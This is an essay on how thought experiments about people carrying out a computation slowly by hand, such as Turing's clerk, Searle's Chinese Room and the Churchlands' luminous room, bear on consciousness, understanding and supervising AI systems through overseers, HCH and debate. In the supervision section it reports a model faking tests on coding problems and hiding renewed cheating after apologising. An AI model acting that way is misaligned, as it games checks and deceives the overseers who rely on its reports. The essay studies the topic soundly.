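# Thought experiments about slow human computation in AI alignment: when they mislead

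## What these thought experiments are and how alignment arguments use them

In a slow-execution thought experiment, we imagine people carrying out or checking a computation by hand, one step at a time, and draw a conclusion about a machine that does the same work fast. Philosophers of mind have used such thought experiments for decades to argue about whether a computer could understand anything. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, use them to argue about how people might supervise machines more capable than themselves.

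A typical case starts from the fact that a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, runs on arithmetic. To produce a reply, a computer combines a long list of fixed numbers, called weights, with numbers that represent the user's text. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Foreman pointed out that anyone with the weights, the exact rules and a sequence of random numbers could do every operation with pen and paper and arrive at the same reply. Foreman imagined a few billion clerks with enormous books of weights and a postal bureaucracy to carry their results. Together they might produce one output in a couple of hundred years. Because this is possible in theory, Foreman thought that language models are probably not conscious.

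Teachers use a smaller version of the picture. In the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Secondary school maths showing that AI systems don't think* (2025), Jane Waite described a lesson about a toy network with one input, three nodes and one output. Pupils change its numbers, watch its output curve move, and find that they need more nodes to fit weather data. The researchers who designed the lesson want pupils to stop believing that such networks understand or know anything, and Waite concluded more generally that AI systems do not think.

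Other people find the same fact reassuring. In the talk *What is an LLM?* (2026), Davis told a Zen community that language models are understandable, since training and using them is "just arithmetic". He did not claim that a patient person could therefore check such a model for anything dangerous, though that is an easy inference to draw. He said that all the weights are open to view, but there are so many that it is hard to analyse how they combine to produce humanlike behaviour. The network he used to explain the idea had 18 weights, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had 175 billion.

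So the same picture has led some people to dismiss the machine and could lead others to trust it. Either conclusion might be true, but the picture alone doesn't establish it.

### The clerk with pencil and paper

Before "computer" meant a machine, it meant a person who worked through long calculations by following written instructions. During the Second World War, Alan Turing wrote such instructions, or programs, in English for the people working on German ciphers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, those people did not need to know what the programs were doing.

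Turing had already put such a clerk at the foundation of the theory of computation. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he asked which processes a person could possibly carry out in computing a number, and he reduced the person's work to simple steps. The clerk writes symbols from a finite stock on a tape, which is a single row of squares. He can see only a fixed number of squares at a time, and he is always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". What he sees and his state of mind together determine his next move. He changes one symbol or shifts his attention to a nearby square, and he may also enter another state of mind. A machine with one internal configuration for each of his states of mind can therefore write the same sequence that he would have written.

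Turing was strict about what counts as one step. A reader of an ordinary mathematical paper can recognise a theorem by its number at a glance. But in a paper long enough to reach Theorem 157767733443477, the reader would have to compare two such numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. Turing therefore refused to treat recognising such a long number as a simple operation.

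In another version of the argument, Turing also removed the states of mind. The clerk may stop and forget all about the work, provided he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing supposed that the clerk does only one step at a sitting, so each note must enable him to carry out one step and write the next note. Everything about the progress of the calculation is then on the paper. A different clerk could therefore take over at any step, and many later thought experiments replace the single clerk with a crowd.

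These limits all apply to what the clerk takes in at one moment. Turing set no limit on the number of steps, sittings or sheets of paper, which was right for his purpose. He wanted to prove that no general process can decide whether a given formula of a certain logical calculus is provable. If a clerk with unlimited time and paper cannot do this, no clerk with less can, so leaving out limits on time and paper made his result stronger. The same omission weakens a claim that something can be done, because a method the clerk would finish eventually may be useless to someone who needs the answer soon.

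In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out. His example played chess. The person following the program does not need to know chess, or even that a game is being played, because a string such as "N-QB7" is a move whether or not he understands it. John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, is also a paper machine.

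The picture suits language models unusually well. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) treats the person with a rule book and paper as the first of three ages of computing, followed by the programmed machine and the language model. Each has a source of instructions, a processor and a memory, and the language model's memory is a text. On Davis's account, the model keeps only this text from one word to the next, which puts it in nearly the same position as Turing's forgetful clerk. It rereads the whole conversation each time and has to write down any intermediate thought it will need later.

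### Intuition pumps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intuition pump* for a thought experiment that works by producing an intuition in the reader rather than by a stated proof. The term comes from his long quarrel with Searle, which began in print in 1980, according to a letter Dennett wrote to The New York Review of Books. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) called the Chinese Room "just an intuition pump", a story that makes one premise of Searle's argument feel obvious rather than the argument itself. Searle had described the story's purpose in much the same way, as a reminder of something rather obvious, but Dennett disagreed that the obvious thing was true.

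An intuition pump can lead to a true belief. Turing said that every argument he could give for his analysis of the clerk was fundamentally an appeal to intuition, and "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He then supported the analysis by proving that a quite different definition, in terms of logical formulae, picks out the same numbers, and by showing that large and familiar classes of numbers are among them. Foreman's clerks have no such additional support so far, so the inference from them to the absence of consciousness is only as good as the intuition they produce.

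### Supervising a more capable system

In this report, an AI system is *aligned* if it is trying to do what the people responsible for it want, or would want if they understood the matter. Developers cannot write this goal directly into a language model. Instead, they train the model by adjusting its weights so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. The scores depend, directly or indirectly, on what people can judge or test. When judges cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both. This will happen often when the system is more capable than its judges.

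Present systems already give some idea of the difficulty. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, collects examples. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet frequently cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot. Because people noticed these cases in work they could read, we can't use them to estimate how often models cheat undetected, and the rate of detection should fall as the work gets harder to follow.

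Three pictures of slow human thought recur in proposals for dealing with this.

- **The imagined overseer.** A person, or a group of people, has unlimited time to study a decision before judging it. The machine should act as this overseer would approve, although no such overseer exists.
- **HCH**, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can call on further copies in the same way. Nobody in the tree does more than a modest amount of thinking, and the hope is that the tree as a whole can answer questions far beyond any one of them.
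- **Debate.** Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides who is right. The hope depends, as Bowkis, in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, explains, on its being easier for a model to refute its opponent's lie than to get a lie of its own past the judge, and Bowkis doubts that people could always judge two sufficiently powerful models.

### The inference behind the pictures

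Foreman's clerks and the patient overseer seem to have little in common, but arguments from them tend to take the same form:

1. A person could carry out, or check, each step.
2. The slow process made up of those steps therefore has some property P.
3. The fast system computes the same thing.
4. So the fast system has P.

P can be a lack of something, such as consciousness for Foreman or thought for Waite. In the hopeful arguments, P is openness to inspection or good judgement. People shift from one of these properties to another, so it matters which one is at issue. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV wrote that AIs "do not understand what they produce". In *Don't dethrone consciousness!* (2026), Hoel agrees with the Pope that language models are not conscious but objects to his claim about understanding, because nobody can simply declare that a system able to discuss most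 subjects understands nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the field "remains deeply divided" on the question of understanding. A thought experiment that settled whether language models are conscious might leave open whether they understand, and vice versa.

Step 2 can fail through *part-to-whole inference*, the assumption that a system has or lacks a property because its parts have or lack it. Turing's paper machine may be beating an opponent at chess even though the person operating it does not know the game. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, uses the error's usual name, the fallacy of composition, and gives the example of a photograph of flowers, which is not about numbers even though a computer stores it as ones and zeros. These examples remove one reason for thinking that a language model cannot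 understand anything, though they do not prove that it can.

Some properties do pass from parts to whole. If every step of a calculation is correct, so is the result, and if a proof starts from true premises and every step preserves truth, its conclusion is true. The reassuring argument is persuasive because it resembles these cases. But if a team of clerks checked all the multiplications behind one of a chatbot's replies and found no mistake, they would know that the machine had run its program correctly, and they could still have learned nothing about whether the program was deceiving the user.

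The third step is the safest for an ordinary program, because Turing's construction guarantees that clerk and machine write the same symbols. It is harder to justify when a mind is involved. In *The pen and paper argument against computational functionalism*, Vasco argues against the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness, since the same program worked through on paper would then be conscious too. A commenter named Toby replied that unlimited paper could also simulate a human brain, which would go on talking and holding its opinions, so the argument would count against consciousness in people as well as machines. Vasco answered that logical operations on paper would match a brain only in its inputs and outputs, but would match a digital computer in its algorithm too. Alignment proposals face a more practical version of this problem. A network that has learned to predict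 what an imagined overseer would say does not compute what the overseer computes. It gives similar answers on the cases that somebody has tried, and whether it does so on the rest has to be tested.

Step 4 fails when P depends on speed, size or cost. Dennett imagined someone defending a missile shield by arguing that the right software could certainly be written, though it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. The slow program computes the right trajectories but lacks the fast one's ability to defend anybody. In oversight, the main danger is that the slow version has something the fast one lacks. A person who works through a computation by hand can stop at any line and ask what it is for, but nobody can do that in time if the machine acts before anyone has read the first page. Size causes a similar problem, because a pupil can take in a network of three nodes at a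 glance, but nobody can take in 175 billion weights that way.

### Standard, method and evidence

Whether slowness is a fair objection depends on what the thought experiment is for. The overseer who thinks for a thousand years is usually a standard, meaning that the right answer is defined as what this person would conclude. Nobody has to wait for the conclusion, so it doesn't matter that the overseer would take too long. The length of time still matters because it can change the person. Someone who has thought about one question for a thousand years may no longer care about the things that made their judgement worth having, which would make them a bad standard.

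Debate with a human judge is a *method* that people intend to run, so the judge's time matters. A judge who needs a day to follow one debate can settle a few hundred a year, while the systems under supervision may produce millions of answers. Adding judges who work in parallel reduces the *elapsed time*, which is how long one waits for the results. It does not reduce the *total work*, which is the number of steps all the judges carry out together, and somebody has to pay for that work.

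Foreman's clerks are meant only to give the reader a reason to believe something about a language model. No one proposes to hire them, so their slowness is not a practical problem, but it may persuade readers more than it should. Two centuries of sorting mail do not look like thinking. That may be because no thinking is going on, or because a reader cannot imagine two centuries of mail at once, and the thought experiment alone gives no way to tell which.

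HCH began as an ideal for an AI system to approximate, but researchers have also tried out small versions of it with real people. Nobody could ever assemble a billion copies of one person, which is a serious objection to HCH as a method but not as an ideal.

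## The Chinese Room: what the worker's ignorance shows about the whole

The best-known slow-execution thought experiment is John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle argued that a person could run a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese, and that therefore no computer could understand Chinese just by running the program. Many of his critics accept the first claim but deny that the second follows, because the person is only one part of the running system. Their objection also matters for alignment, where people make similar inferences about a whole system from a worker's good judgement or good intentions.

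### The story

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. It relied on a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in a place such as a restaurant. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. Some people in the field held that a program like this literally understood the story. Searle called the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind *strong AI*. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

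Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like "meaningless squiggles". He receives three batches of it, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another by shape alone, and for choosing which symbols to hand back in response to the third batch. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the rules the program, but he knows none of this.

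The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that to a reader outside the room his answers in both languages look like a native speaker's. Searle thought it obvious that the man in the room would understand the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He argued that a computer running the program has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

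### Two arguments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that rests directly on the story:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also gave a more general argument with no room in it. In the version from Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, the premises are these:

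1. Programs are formal, or *syntactic*. Their rules pick out symbols by shape, without regard to meaning.
2. Human minds have contents, or *semantics*. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.

Searle concluded that a program does not constitute a mind, and that running one does not guarantee a mind, whatever it runs on. This claim is narrower than people often suppose. He agreed that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he left open whether people might someday build thinking things out of other materials.

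The argument depends most on the third premise, which Searle defended in two ways. He wrote that the Chinese Room had demonstrated it, but also that it was "at one level" true by definition, and he told his critics Paul and Patricia Churchland that he considered it a logical truth. If it is, the room only illustrates the premise, and faults in the story don't weaken it. If it isn't, the premise needs the story's support, and it matters whether we can infer anything about the whole from the man's ignorance.

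Several critics doubt that the premise, read as a definition, has much to do with computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A running program, unlike one sitting on a shelf, is a physical process with causes and effects, and we can't work out what that process can do from a definition of "syntax".

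Searle replied that nothing in the process determines what the symbols mean. In the room, he could decide that they stood for chess moves, and someone watching through the window could read them as stock market predictions. Other philosophers think that causal connections to the world could determine meaning. On their view, roughly, an internal state means "kiwi" if it has the right causal connection to kiwis and the system uses it to represent their presence. A robot body with a camera could give the computer such connections. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man would not know what these meant either. So his defense of the general argument still relied on what the man understands.

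### A mill, a stadium and a nation

Gottfried Leibniz had used a similar thought experiment in his *Monadology*. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to machines. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain would see at best squirts of chemicals between neurons. Anyone who thinks brains produce perception therefore has to accept that the visitor could fail to see it there.

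A closer forerunner is a Soviet science fiction story, *The Game* (1961) by Anatoly Dneprov, the pen name of the physicist Anatoly Mickevich. A professor named Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium. Each of them receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result. After four hours, none of them knows what the calculations were for. The next day Zarubin tells them that they acted as a computer, the Ural, and translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. He takes this as proof that machines don't think.

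One of the mathematicians, Golovin, objects that nobody claimed a single neuron has thoughts, since a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to everyone taking part. This makes Golovin's idea sound silly but gives no reason to think it false. The most common reply to Searle and the most common way of dismissing that reply were therefore both in print 19 years before his paper.

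In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organised by telephone. Each citizen has a list of numbers to call whenever their phone rings, and the calls reproduce the pattern in which neurons trigger one another in the brain of someone in pain. Block was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. If functionalism is true, the nation could be in pain even if no citizen felt any.

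In 1984 David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and fully aware of its work. The neurons would find it implausible that their release of neurotransmitters produced somebody who understood English, and they would be wrong. Even if every neuron thought only in Chinese, Cole would still understand English and no Chinese. His example shows that a worker's sense of what is plausible is poor evidence about the whole, though it doesn't show that Block's nation feels pain.

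### The systems reply

Golovin's objection became known as the systems reply. According to this reply, the man in the room is only a part, like a computer's processor, and the whole system understands Chinese. That system also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and the paper on which he keeps intermediate results.

Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head, without the room. (Whether anyone could memorise such a rule book depends on its size.) The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. So the system doesn't either, Searle argued, "because the system is just a part of him".

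Searle expected his critics to say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since it can also be described as processing information. He also objected that the systems reply begs the question, because its defenders insist without argument that the system must understand.

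That last charge is fair against anyone who says the system understands simply because its answers are good. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, accepted it and made the more modest objection that Searle's inference is invalid. The man's failure to understand doesn't imply that the system fails to understand. A company, for example, may have sold pyjamas to Korea even though its cleaner never has. Copeland did not claim that the system understands, and in the case of Schank's program he thought it didn't.

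Searle's argument about the man who memorises the rules is valid only with the extra premise that no part of a person can do something the person can't. Copeland constructed a counterexample. Researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain without damaging his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future, and the researchers connect it to a keyboard and a screen. The man sees the proofs appear but doesn't understand them, so a part of him can do what he can't. Searle could insist that the man is now able to prove theorems, whatever he says about it. But then the memoriser could also be wrong when he says he understands no Chinese, and Searle's whole case depends on that statement.

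Others objected that the memoriser has not become the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Block and Cole both compared him to someone with multiple personalities. On this view, one personality speaks only English and another speaks only Chinese, so the first one's ignorance is no evidence about the second. In a similar argument about levels of description, John Haugeland argued that Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out the operations that make up another mind, and that the answer describes only the person carrying them out. Searle's comparison of the two subsystems has this fault because it describes Chinese as "squiggle squiggle", which is how it looks to the English speaker.

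The stomach is a harder case for critics who rely on input and output alone. Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends functionalism, answered that functionalists care about how a system produces its behaviour. He had in mind a system that perceives, draws inferences, and makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world. A stomach does none of this, but a room that only matches questions with stock answers might not qualify either. Judging the room by Rey's standard therefore requires looking at its program, which Searle describes only in outline.

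### The virtual mind reply

Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested a different reply, called the virtual mind reply, as soon as Searle's paper appeared. It holds that neither the man nor the room understands Chinese, but running the program may create another mind that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this mind to a character in a video game. The character may be clever and speak Chinese, while another character on the same console is stupid and speaks only English, and the console has neither set of traits.

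Cole argued for this reply by imagining the conversation in more detail. Schank's program could handle only a few questions about restaurants, but Searle meant his conclusion to cover any program, including one that could talk like a person about anything. If someone outside asks in Chinese how tall you are, where you live and what you had for breakfast, the answers don't describe Searle, and his beliefs, memories and wishes play no part in producing them. Cole also imagined a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. Each speaker denies knowing the other's language. One mind can't have both sets of traits, so if there are minds here, neither of them is the man's.

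Cole's argument shows whose understanding it would be if there were any, but not that there is any. Two incompatible sets of answers are evidence of two characters, but the dispute is over whether such characters have minds.

The physicist Roger Penrose found the idea very implausible. He imagined the room enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and doubted that a disembodied understanding could arise from their work without affecting the consciousness of any of them. This is close to what Zarubin told Golovin, and Cole's conscious neurons could raise the same objection to Cole's own understanding. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has defended Searle for decades, also dismissed virtual minds as extravagant metaphysics, but he had a further reason for siding with Searle, to do with consciousness.

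### What passes from the worker to the whole

If these objections to Searle's inference are right, the man's ignorance does not settle whether the whole understands Chinese, and his other traits do not settle whether the whole shares them. In one of Searle's examples, the people outside ask in Chinese what his favourite colour is. He follows the rules and hands back symbols that mean his favourite is blue but he also likes green a lot. The answer depends on the rule book, so he might detest blue. He does not learn that anyone asked about colours or that he expressed a preference.

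Likewise, the worker's moral traits don't carry over to the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the man inside a giant robot, following his rules while it smashes much of Tokyo. He is not guilty, because he doesn't know what the robot is doing, and for the same reason his good character doesn't prevent the destruction. An honest man in the original room could hand out a lie, or instructions for a crime, and an inspector who examined only the man would find nothing wrong. So if someone argues that a system is safe because good people carry out all its steps, we need to know how their goodness could affect what the system does.

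Workers' laziness or mistakes can sometimes affect the output, even when their opinions can't. Cole allowed that the man's industriousness matters, since a lazy worker might never finish an answer. In Dneprov's stadium, one mathematician gets dizzy and leaves before the end, and the last word of the translation comes out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort".

How much of the worker's knowledge and values reaches the answers depends on how much the rules let him decide. Searle's rules leave him nothing to decide. If his English instructions were instead to read each question and answer as he thought best, the answers would express his knowledge and values. Most real organisations fall between these two cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has used the Chinese Room to argue against HCH. The difference matters there because HCH's workers read their questions and use their judgement.

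### What remains in dispute

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle later described his conclusion differently, writing in 2010 that the argument had shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or for *intentionality*, the property of being about something. The entry notes that the original argument doesn't directly support the change from understanding to consciousness. But some of Searle's defenders think consciousness was always the real issue. The philosopher Terence Horgan holds that genuine intentionality requires conscious experience. Harnad thinks even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world through its senses could lack the feeling of understanding.

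Copeland's objection shows that the man's ignorance proves nothing about the whole, but it leaves open whether anything in the room feels anything, and no reply about systems can settle that. Block's position shows that someone can accept the systems reply and still doubt that the system feels anything, since he was among the first to press that reply and also invented the telephone nation.

Critics object to making understanding depend on consciousness. Daniel Dennett thought Searle had confused the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness* of meaning can't. Cole adds that if a system without "real" understanding could behave exactly like one with it, no test could tell them apart, and natural selection could never have favoured real understanding. This makes Searle's view much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove the view false.

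This dispute is central to the question of whether a machine can suffer, but it matters much less for predicting what the machine will do. People in the path of the robot in Tokyo, for example, have to stop it whether or not it is conscious.

### The room and language models

In 1990 Searle extended his argument to neural networks, which language models run on, by replacing the room with a gym. He imagined a hall full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's nodes and connections. None of them understands Chinese, and he thought the hall as a whole had no way to learn the meaning of a Chinese word. In Copeland's more detailed version, the players hand one another green tokens to excite and red tokens to inhibit, following lists of how many to give to whom. During training, they change the lists as a trainer shouts instructions. No amount of this would teach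 a player Chinese, but as with the cleaner and the pyjamas, we can't infer from this whether the gym as a whole could learn it.

Copeland also objected that the gym only simulates a network, so it might lack an understanding that the real network has. Searle himself had warned that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. This objection is weaker for today's language models, which are themselves programs, so Foreman's clerks would be running the model and not just simulating it.

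Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models fatally undermine the Chinese Room. Their fluency alone can't do that, because Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect. Asking a model can't settle the matter either, because the dispute is about whether such output is evidence of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 2024 ChatGPT replied that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand meaning.

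Evidence from inside the models is more useful. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews studies in which models solved tasks that researchers had thought required humanlike cognition, and others in which models failed in revealing ways. It covers abilities such as symbolic reasoning, keeping track of what other people believe, and strategies for deception. It also reviews methods such as circuit tracing, which researchers use to follow the steps inside a network that lead to a particular answer. With these methods, researchers can at least examine the whole system, whereas the Chinese Room directs attention to the worker, who everybody agrees doesn't understand Chinese. A follower of Searle could still call everything researchers find this way more syntax.

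The better sceptical arguments are about the whole system too. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two. Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who write to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It has never seen anything the messages are about, and Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however large it grows. The systems reply doesn't answer this argument, because the story has no ignorant worker. The argument is weaker when applied to the many models that now also learn from images and from the results of their own actions.

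In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue, without a thought experiment of this kind, that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. They reject the replies that a model could borrow its meanings from the people whose language it uses and that meaning comes from the relations between concepts. A critic who thinks that research on models' internal workings has found something like intentions will deny their second premise.

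Even so, Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. People can presumably gain false beliefs in the same way, so a sentence that means nothing on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view could still badly mislead a user.

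## Whether running slowly changes what a computation is

The man in Searle's room might need years to answer a question that an electronic computer would answer in a second. Some critics think this slowness misleads us, because we picture a process too slow to look like thought and conclude that no thought is there. Others think the slowness changes the system, so that it lacks something the fast version has. Either claim could be true without the other, since the first is about our judgement and the second is about the room itself.

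In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) report that Searle insisted speed was strictly irrelevant, since a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. They answer him with a thought experiment about light.

### The luminous room

Their thought experiment supports an argument with the same form as Searle's general argument about syntax and semantics:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
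2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it.

It seems to follow that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it. But light consists of electromagnetic waves, as James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864, so something must be wrong with the premises. Churchland and Churchland imagine one of Maxwell's contemporaries defending the third premise with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but the man sees nothing.

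He produces no visible light because he pumps far too slowly. Suppose he makes two full strokes a second. Visible light oscillates about 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, 250 trillion times faster. (Churchland and Churchland put the factor at 10¹⁵, which would fit a man who takes two seconds over each stroke.) He would need about eight million years to complete as many oscillations as orange light completes in one second. His waves would be 150,000 kilometres long, nearly twelve times the width of the Earth, while those of orange light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The human retina doesn't respond to waves that long and weak.

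Maxwell could truthfully reply that the room is full of light too faint to notice. Churchland and Churchland think people in the 1860s would have laughed at him and pointed out that the room was pitch-black. He could only have answered that the third premise begs the question, that the experiment shows nothing about the nature of light, and that settling the matter would take further research. As real failures of imagination, they cite Bishop Berkeley, who could not see how compression waves in air could be sound, and William Blake and Goethe, who found it inconceivable that light might consist of small particles.

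The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker thought the main problem with the Chinese Room was its slowness. In his version of the comparison, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man with the magnet slows the waves until people no longer see them as light, and Searle slows the computation until people no longer think of it as understanding, because understanding is ordinarily much faster. Pinker also thought Searle was mostly exploring how English speakers use the word "understand", which they are reluctant to apply outside certain stereotypical conditions.

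The luminous room shows that an argument like Searle's can go wrong, but it doesn't show that Searle's does. If the man waved a wooden spoon instead of a magnet, he would also see no light, and he would be right to conclude that the spoon gave off none. We can tell the two cases apart because physicists have a well-tested theory of light. Nobody has a comparable theory of understanding, so the Chinese Room's apparent lack of understanding could be like either case. Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the room understands no Chinese, but their reason was that rule-governed symbol manipulation had performed badly at things brains do well, such as recognising objects. They did not count slowness alone against a system. They thought that if someone could organise enough people to copy every pathway in a brain, the result might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain",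 and that we should presume it could think.

Searle replied that the two cases are not analogous. The electromagnetic account of light is about physical causes, so it made sense to wait for more physics. But the 0s and 1s of a program have no physical properties to discover, and their only power is to bring about the next step when the machine runs. He argued that if "syntax" means the abstract program, it has no causal powers and the comparison with electromagnetism fails. If it means the physics of the machine running the program, the comparison works but doesn't help strong AI, which holds that the physics doesn't matter as long as the program is right.

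This dilemma is a problem for only some of his critics. A program has no speed until something runs it, so anyone who says that a fast computer would understand but a slow room running the same program would not has admitted that the right program isn't enough for understanding. Pinker's objection avoids this problem because he can say that the slow room understands as much as the fast computer and that we merely fail to notice.

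### Whether people really judge by speed

Psychologists have tested a claim close to the psychological one that Pinker's objection depends on. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, by Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, reports four studies in which people attributed more mind to things that moved at about human speed than to things that moved faster or slower. In the first, 240 people rated how fast animals, plants and a rock moved and how much each seemed to have a mind. Among the animals, ratings of mind fell as speed got further from human speed, whether faster or slower, and brain weight did not predict these ratings.

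People already have opinions about sloths and houseflies, so the second study used unfamiliar things. Sixty-three students watched short films of robots, moving shapes and plastic figures. Each student saw some films at about human walking pace, some slowed down and some sped up, and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each figure seemed. The same figure seemed to have more of a mind at walking pace than at the other speeds. In the fourth study, the researchers changed how fast a purple blob appeared to move by changing the speed of the cartoon people behind it.

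These results support the idea that slowness lowers people's estimate of a mind regardless of what is there, since the robots and plastic figures themselves didn't change between films. But the effect may not be specific to minds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, in *Timescale Halo*, showed people videos of pedestrians and found that they judged those walking at an average speed more favourably in general. The studies also concern movement, and the slowest films ran at about a fourteenth of normal speed, whereas Foreman's clerks are billions of times slower than the machine whose work they do. The bias probably gets no weaker over that range, but nobody has measured it there.

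### Dennett's two machines

The luminous room also illustrates the second claim, because slow waves can't do everything that fast ones can. No plant could grow by the light of the man's magnet, and someone who uses "light" to mean only what people can see would be right to call the room dark. Dennett thought something similar was true of minds.

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett compares two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other. Borrowing an example from Searle, he suggests building the slow one from beer cans tied together with string. In one sense the two machines have the same capabilities, since they give the same output for any input. But only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. If it takes a tenth of a second to work out where to put a robot's foot, the slow one takes about 28 hours, and by then the robot has fallen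 over.

Dennett thought that a mind's speed matters only relative to its surroundings, and that no special speed brings a mind into being. A controller succeeds if it responds in the time available, and it would still succeed if its response time and the time available were both a million times longer. In a universe where everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but if it were then moved to our universe it would be, in Dennett's words, "worse than moronic".

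Dennett reached this view through a puzzle about *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story of intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Someone had objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because in two dimensions you can't connect even five things to one another without wires crossing. Dennett answered that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A two-dimensional brain could then compute whatever a three-dimensional one could, but the waiting would slow it down. He made the same point about computers that do one thing at a time, which can in principle compute whatever a computer with many processors can, though often not soon enough to be useful.

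Dennett then went further and suggested that no digital computer might ever be fast enough to match a person's control of a body in real time. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of 1987 could manage. The true figure might be higher if neurons used the rapid chemistry inside them, but another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him that they couldn't, because the results would spread too slowly through the cell. Dennett called his argument inconclusive, but said that if he ever met something with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet that an organic brain controlled it. The largest supercomputers now exceed Sejnowski's figure about a thousandfold, so that bet looks worse than it did. This doesn't affect the comparison of the two machines,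 which holds for any hardware.

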